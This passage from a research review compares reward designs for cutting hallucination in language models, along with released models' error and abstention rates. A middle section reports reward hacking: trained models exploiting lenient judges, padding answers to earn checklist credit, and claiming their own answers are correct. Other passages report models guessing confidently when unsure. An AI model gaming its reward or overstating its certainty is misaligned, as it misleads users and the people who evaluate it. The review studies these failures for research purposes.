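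The studies also differ in how far training could move the model. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a KL coefficient of 0.003. They also had a rule to stop training when general abilities slipped, which makes it less surprising that the model stayed useful. Wang and colleagues list no KL coefficient and used a learning rate three times as high. In their early support-only runs with DeepSeek, answers shrank sharply within a few steps, so they added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge.

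The training prompts differed too. Half of Wang and colleagues' prompts included a document, and the model was rewarded for keeping to it, which does little to prepare a model for writing stories. Chen and colleagues trained only on ordinary chatbot requests, much like those in AlpacaEval.

The two teams also measured usefulness differently. AlpacaEval corrects for length, so a concise answer can score well, whereas a checklist lowers the score for every missing point.

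The KL penalty is the best-supported explanation for this disagreement, because Binary RAR itself produced short answers when Chen and colleagues weakened the penalty. Neither team isolated the effects of the definition of an error, the prompts or the measure of usefulness.

### All-or-nothing scoring and partial credit

Chen and colleagues reject partial credit for accuracy. Wang and colleagues argue for a softer reward, but they also keep an all-or-nothing verdict on accuracy and add partial credit only for coverage, which Chen and colleagues did not test. Wang and colleagues warn against multiplying the accuracy and coverage scores, which would let an error cancel all credit for coverage, but they report no figures for such a reward.

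Under the full mixture, if a checklist has ten required points, each adds 0.032 to the reward, while a fully supported answer adds 0.5. Ignoring the small relevance term, including another point raises the expected reward if it lowers the chance of a fully supported answer by less than 6.4 percentage points. Once an answer contains an error, it has already lost the 0.5, so further points raise the expected reward whatever the risk of another error. Closed-book biographies almost never pass the accuracy check, so for them the mixture works much like the checklist alone.

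*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) examines a simpler version of this choice, in which an output should meet two requirements. If one is much easier than the other, giving half a point for each may teach the model only the easier one. Rewarding only outputs that meet both can teach both, provided that the starting model sometimes produces such outputs. An all-or-nothing reward for accuracy is therefore more promising for answers based on documents, where Qwen got 44% of answers fully right before training, than for biographies, which it almost always gets partly wrong. The study also found cases where partial credit worked and all-or-nothing scoring failed.

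Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, trained a customer-support agent, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, to answer questions about a referral programme. They used past replies by human operators as checklists, but found that the agent's records supported only 74.8% of the claims in those replies. They compared rewards based on precision (the share of the agent's claims that its records supported), on coverage of the operators' claims, and on the F1 score combining the two.

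| Reward | Answers flagged for hallucination, % | Customer's need addressed, % |
|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 24.8 | 61.8 |
| Coverage only | 76.7 | 86.8 |
| F1, all operator claims | 39.1 | 72.6 |
| F1, verified operator claims | 32.5 | 68.3 |

The same trade-off appears here, though these answers also draw on supplied evidence. Stoianov and colleagues then replaced F1 with precision multiplied by (0.3 + 0.7 × coverage), so an accurate answer that covers nothing still gets some credit. With the rest of the reward unchanged, this reduced the share of flagged answers from 17.2% to 12.3% and slightly increased the share that addressed the customer's need. Multiplying accuracy by coverage can therefore work when accuracy is scored by degree rather than as all-or-nothing.

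Their live trial also shows that an automatic measure of usefulness can be misleading. By that measure, the final agent addressed the customer's need in 71.5% of test cases, compared with 80.4% for a version trained by imitation. But with real customers, the final agent closed 84.4% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 82.2% for the imitation version, and made fewer critical errors (0.9% against 3.1%). Closing a conversation doesn't always mean solving the customer's problem, but in a later trial against the company's older bot, fewer customers came back within 48 hours.

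### When the checklist rewards the wrong things

A checklist can more easily list what an answer should include than everything it should avoid. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that 90.2% of the weight in a large collection of medical and science checklists rewards answers for including something. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on these checklists with a strong judge, then asked three frontier models to compare its answers with the untrained model's. The frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the medical checklists, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they were not. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07 and factual correctness had fallen by 0.85.

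Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on the same medical collection in *Eat Your Precision*. When they rewarded only coverage, it rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but answers became almost four times as long and beat the untrained model's only 3.1% of the time. They then added two items to each checklist, requiring that everything in the answer be necessary and correct. This raised the win rate only to 4.3%, because the model could still earn credit on all the other items by adding text.

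The successful reward used F1 to combine coverage with precision, measured over the whole answer as the share of sentences that were both necessary and correct. The model trained with this reward covered 32.5% of the checklist and won 68.0% of comparisons. A simple average of the two scores gave only 26.2% coverage, because a high score on one can offset a low score on the other in an average. However, the trained model's answers were about as factually correct as the untrained model's, so the precision score mainly prevented the harm that rewarding coverage alone had done.

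### How training finds a judge's mistakes

All these rewards depend on a judge model, and training makes some of its mistakes more common. Mahmoud and colleagues compared runs with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they took the checklist items the model had just begun to earn credit for and measured the share that all three frontier models rejected. With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge had wrongly credited only 10.3% of medical items. These percentages are shares of different sets of items, but a judge's error rate before training is clearly a poor predictor of how much of the later improvement will be real.

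The most common mistake, about a third of the total, was giving full credit to an answer that met only part of a requirement. For example, a judge might accept "Austen published *Emma* in 1815" for an item that also asks whose name was on the title page. Other work describes related problems. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), models earned credit by asserting that their own answers were correct. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), scores from a stronger judge rose and then fell, while scores from the training judge kept improving.

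A more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) taught a small model to produce a few kinds of empty answer that some judges accept, then trained it on maths problems. The model exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited one with 93.3% accuracy in only one. Exploitation depended on how often the model produced a given kind of empty answer multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of the main runs with exploitation, the model first exploited the kind with the highest product.

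Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where an accepted empty answer may be the only one in its group to earn a reward. Biographies of obscure people could create the same conditions under an all-or-nothing reward, if the judge misses the errors in one biography and fails the others in its group. But Lyu and colleagues used no KL penalty and deliberately taught the model to give empty answers, so their results don't show how often exploitation would occur in factual training.

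Most of this research relies on a judge's opinion to measure the true quality of an answer. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided this by asking models to explain the decisions of access-control programs. Each program allows or blocks a request according to ten features, so the researchers could calculate exactly which features mattered. When the reward depended only on whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, the model learned to cite extra ones. Its score under that reward reached 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. A reward for recall alone had the same effect. Training on the exact score raised the true score to 0.871 on average.

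Judges that were too generous did 2.3 times as much damage as judges that were too harsh, for the same amount of error in ranking answers. A second set of experiments confirmed the direction of this difference but not its size. A language-model judge that ranked explanations almost correctly did no measurable harm. The experiments used models of about 4 billion parameters to explain rules they were given, so the figures may not apply to factual recall.

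Binary RAR's judge is lenient in this sense, so a model could learn to choose details too obscure for the passages to cover. Chen and colleagues' stricter tests would have revealed this if it were common, but they showed far fewer wrong claims after training. The trained model apparently didn't rely on the loophole, though it might with longer training or a weaker KL penalty.

Several experiments on long answers used the same scoring method for training and testing, so their results need checking by a different judge or by people. Arunkumar and colleagues advise designers to prefer harsh judges to generous ones. But in long answers, a harsh judge also discourages true claims that it can't confirm. A separate reward for covering verified points, like the one Stoianov and colleagues used, encourages the model to keep them.

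## What released models show

Most of the experiments described so far trained open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Many people use much larger models. Developers publish some error rates for these in system cards, the reports on testing and safeguards released with a new model, and independent testers publish others. The figures that separate correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions come from short questions.

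### Reasoning models in 2025

OpenAI (2025) trained o3 and o4-mini to reason using large-scale reinforcement learning. In their system card, it reported an awkward result from comparing them with an earlier reasoning model, o1, on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, its own set of questions about people. The table gives percentages, and the last column is 100 minus the two published rates, assuming that both are shares of all questions.

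| Test and model | Correct | Wrong | Neither (computed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47 | 44 | 9 |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49 | 51 | 0 |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20 | 79 | 1 |
| PersonQA, o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 |

On PersonQA, o3 gave 12 more correct answers per hundred questions than o1 and 17 more wrong ones, so about 41% of the additional answers were right. OpenAI said that o3 makes more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate, and that finding the cause would take more research. Scoring answers only on accuracy would encourage this pattern, and Shi and colleagues similarly found that models abstained less after ordinary reinforcement learning, but the system card doesn't describe the rewards. Willison (2025) wasn't sure that the PersonQA result deserved the headlines it got, and said that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI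 had shared no further details of the test.

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares reasoning models with the models they were built from, or the nearest available equivalent. It groups the reasoning models by training method. Some were trained first to imitate worked examples of reasoning and then by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Others had only one of these stages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after this training for seven of the 12 pairs.

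| Training | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Both stages | Qwen3-32B | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
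| Imitation only | DeepSeek's distilled Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Imitation only | DeepSeek's distilled Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |

All four models trained with both stages became more accurate on both tests. Yao and colleagues conclude that using both stages generally reduces hallucination and that using either alone tends to increase it. But they measured only accuracy, so a model that abstained more would appear to hallucinate more. By their measure, o3 would count as an improvement on o1, although they cite o3 as having worse hallucination. Some of the lost accuracy may not involve false statements, since the models trained only by reinforcement learning often got stuck repeating themselves.

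Yao and colleagues also used different baselines. They compared three of the four fully trained models with chat models or with the same model with reasoning switched off, but they compared the models trained only by reinforcement learning with base models, which had only learned to predict text.

Their probe results are more relevant to abstention. They trained probes to read a model's uncertainty from its activations, and found that models with only one of the two stages had partly lost this information. Such a model would be harder to train with a reward for abstaining, because it would have less information on which to base the decision.

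Later work hasn't settled whether reasoning models hallucinate more. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), describes growing evidence that they do, but reports that researchers still disagree about models with complete training. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models with questions about terms and entities that don't exist, found that reasoning models hallucinated more than others. They were more likely to abstain when asked whether something existed, but did substantially worse on other prompts, such as requests for a date or place. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to be the whole cause. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, hallucinated less at medium reasoning effort than at low, although it also tended to run past the token limit at medium.

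### Net scores in late 2026

The clearest recent figures come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. It was developed at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining neither raises nor lowers it. TruthRL's reward uses the same scoring: +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

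The company also publishes a "hallucination rate" that differs from both conventions described earlier. It divides wrong answers by all replies that weren't correct, including partial answers and abstentions. If *A* is the share of correct answers and *h* is this rate, the net score is *A* − *h*(1 − *A*), which gives

$$A = \frac{\text{net score} + h}{1 + h}$$

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that it answered about 59% of questions correctly (0.65/1.11). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has a reported accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it answered 22% of questions incorrectly. The limits for the other two models come from their places in the published rankings.

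| Model and setting | Net score | Correct, % | Wrong, % | Partial or declined, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 54 | 59 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 48 | at most 66 | at most 18 | at least 16 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | 46 | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | at most 46 | at most 48 | 2 to 4 | at least 50 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gives the most correct answers of any model on the leaderboard, but its hallucination rate by the company's definition is about 69%. When it doesn't know an answer, it usually guesses wrong instead of abstaining. Per hundred questions, it gives about nine more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon and 17 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a correct one does good. No OpenAI model is in the top three for net score, accuracy or hallucination rate.

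Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but it declines or only partly answers at least half of the questions. The rate is a poor measure of knowledge, as an earlier leader shows more clearly. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, as having the lowest rate, at 1%. By definition, that model declined or only partly answered 99% of the questions it didn't get right.

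Models have improved considerably on this test within a year. When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that leading models scored only slightly above zero. In April 2026, it reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%. A new version of the test dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the later figures probably understate the improvement. Other changes make small differences in scores unreliable. In August 2026, for instance, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that grade answers in its wider set of tests, and scores rose slightly.

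The companies' rankings have also changed. At the launch, Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates, while Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy. A year later, Claude models have the highest accuracy and Gemini models have the lowest hallucination rates. A company's models can evidently become more or less cautious from one generation to the next.

Training on the published questions probably doesn't explain the high scores. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated (0.991), and the average difference was only 0.2 points.

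### What the system cards report

Anthropic's system cards describe the same trade-off between answering more and making fewer errors. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 on closed-book factual questions and gave more correct and more incorrect answers, the same pattern as o3 compared with o1. Mythos 5.1's net score was slightly lower than Mythos 5's.

Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview was far more cautious on a multilingual test of factual questions. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its system card, the model answered 12.1% of the questions wrongly and was unsure about 55.2%, which leaves about 33% correct. A model that is cautious on average can still give overconfident replies. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, it found a "surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

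OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests factual accuracy on real ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI measured how often a new reply contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged error. OpenAI reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the largest improvements at low reasoning settings.

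These conversations are closer to ordinary use than trivia questions are, but the results are harder to interpret. Each reply is judged on whether it contains any error, as in Binary RAR, so a shorter reply or a refusal is more likely to pass. The card doesn't report how many correct claims the replies contained or how often the model declined to answer. The selection could also favour Astra if some of the flagged errors came from GPT-5.6 Sol, since the test would then include questions chosen because Sol had got them wrong.

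Other results in the card make it less likely that Astra simply writes less. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations graded against checklists written by doctors, its replies averaged 1,760 characters, compared with 1,764 for Sol. On the professional version, Astra's score rose from 60.5 to 64.7 while its replies became about 1% shorter. These scores are adjusted for length, so a 3,000-character reply on the professional version loses almost three points. But the checklists measure overall quality, so the scores can't be used to tell how many false claims remain.

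OpenAI also tested whether the models would report being unable to search the web, by giving them tasks that normally require a search and making the tool unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol failed to report the problem ten times as often as Astra. Reporting an unavailable tool resembles declining a question with missing information more than recognising a gap in stored knowledge, since the tool's failure is visible to the model.

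A percentage drop in false claims in long answers can be misleading when the length of the answers is unknown. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on questions about medicine, law and finance. A model that wrote half as much at the same error rate would also make about half as many false claims.

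### Short and long answers from the same model

We found no model released in the second half of 2026 with published error rates for both short and long closed-book answers. Readers therefore can't tell from AA-Omniscience rankings which model writes the most accurate biography.

Two older open models allow a small comparison, because Wang and colleagues tested both before training them. MiMo-7B gave fewer wrong answers than Qwen3-4B on the short-answer tests, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, but a larger share of its claims were wrong on the long-answer tests, biographies and LongFact.

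MiMo's advantage on SimpleQA came entirely from abstaining. It declined to answer about 47% of the questions, compared with 27% for Qwen, and gave slightly fewer correct answers. Despite this higher abstention rate, its long answers were no more accurate than Qwen's. A comparison of two small models, with only 100 questions in each long test, can't establish a general pattern, but the reversal is a reason to test long answers directly rather than rely on short-answer rankings.

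### Whether benchmarks still reward guessing

In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined how the field's main benchmarks treat "I don't know" and concluded that they "overwhelmingly penalize uncertainty". They argued for changing how existing benchmarks are scored, because adding a few hallucination tests would not be enough. They also quoted an observation in Stanford's annual *AI Index* for 2025 that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction".

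Since then, tests that penalise errors have become more prominent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes AA-Omniscience in its chapter on responsible AI. Artificial Analysis also uses it as one of the nine tests in its Intelligence Index, which ranks models by their combined results. Developers that want to rank high on the index now have some reason to discourage wrong guesses.

This is still mostly the kind of change that Kalai and colleagues thought insufficient, since it adds a new test without changing how older ones are scored. Several of the other eight tests in the index grade completed work. FrontierCode, for example, grades a model's change to a software project by whether the project's maintainer would accept it. A model that honestly says it couldn't find a solution presumably gets no credit there.

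One test has changed its scoring in the way they recommended, at least for errors. The current version of Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. A legal document can contain many claims, so this rule matters for long answers. But the graders check the work against the documents supplied with the task, so the rule mainly penalises intrinsic hallucination. The rule also resembles the all-or-nothing rewards that led some models to write less, although the checklist's other requirements should discourage very short documents.

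### Separating the reward from everything else

None of these results can be credited to a particular reward, because the developers don't say which rewards they used for factual answers. The training section of the GPT-6 Astra card says that OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to teach its models to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise mistakes. It doesn't say how a wrong date or an "I don't know" was scored during training. Astra might make fewer errors because of a new reward, better training data, or both.

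Size alone can lower the error rate. OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse than o1 on PersonQA because smaller models know less about the world. Artificial Analysis suggested that Grok 4's lead in accuracy at the 2025 launch might come from its reported 3 trillion parameters. When two models are trained with the same reward and abstain below an even chance of being right, the one that has stored more facts will still make fewer errors if it is sure of more of its answers.

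Access to search causes a similar problem, because a model that looks up Austen's publisher may give the right name without getting better at recognising what it doesn't know. In its account of the test on flagged conversations, OpenAI doesn't say whether the models could search the web.

Comparing successive models from one developer removes only some of these differences. OpenAI could have changed the data, size and reward together between o1 and o3, as could Anthropic between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Yao and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of training in their comparisons for reinforcement learning alone, because they know which model each trained model started from. But even these comparisons omit the share of questions each model declined, which a reward for abstaining is supposed to change.
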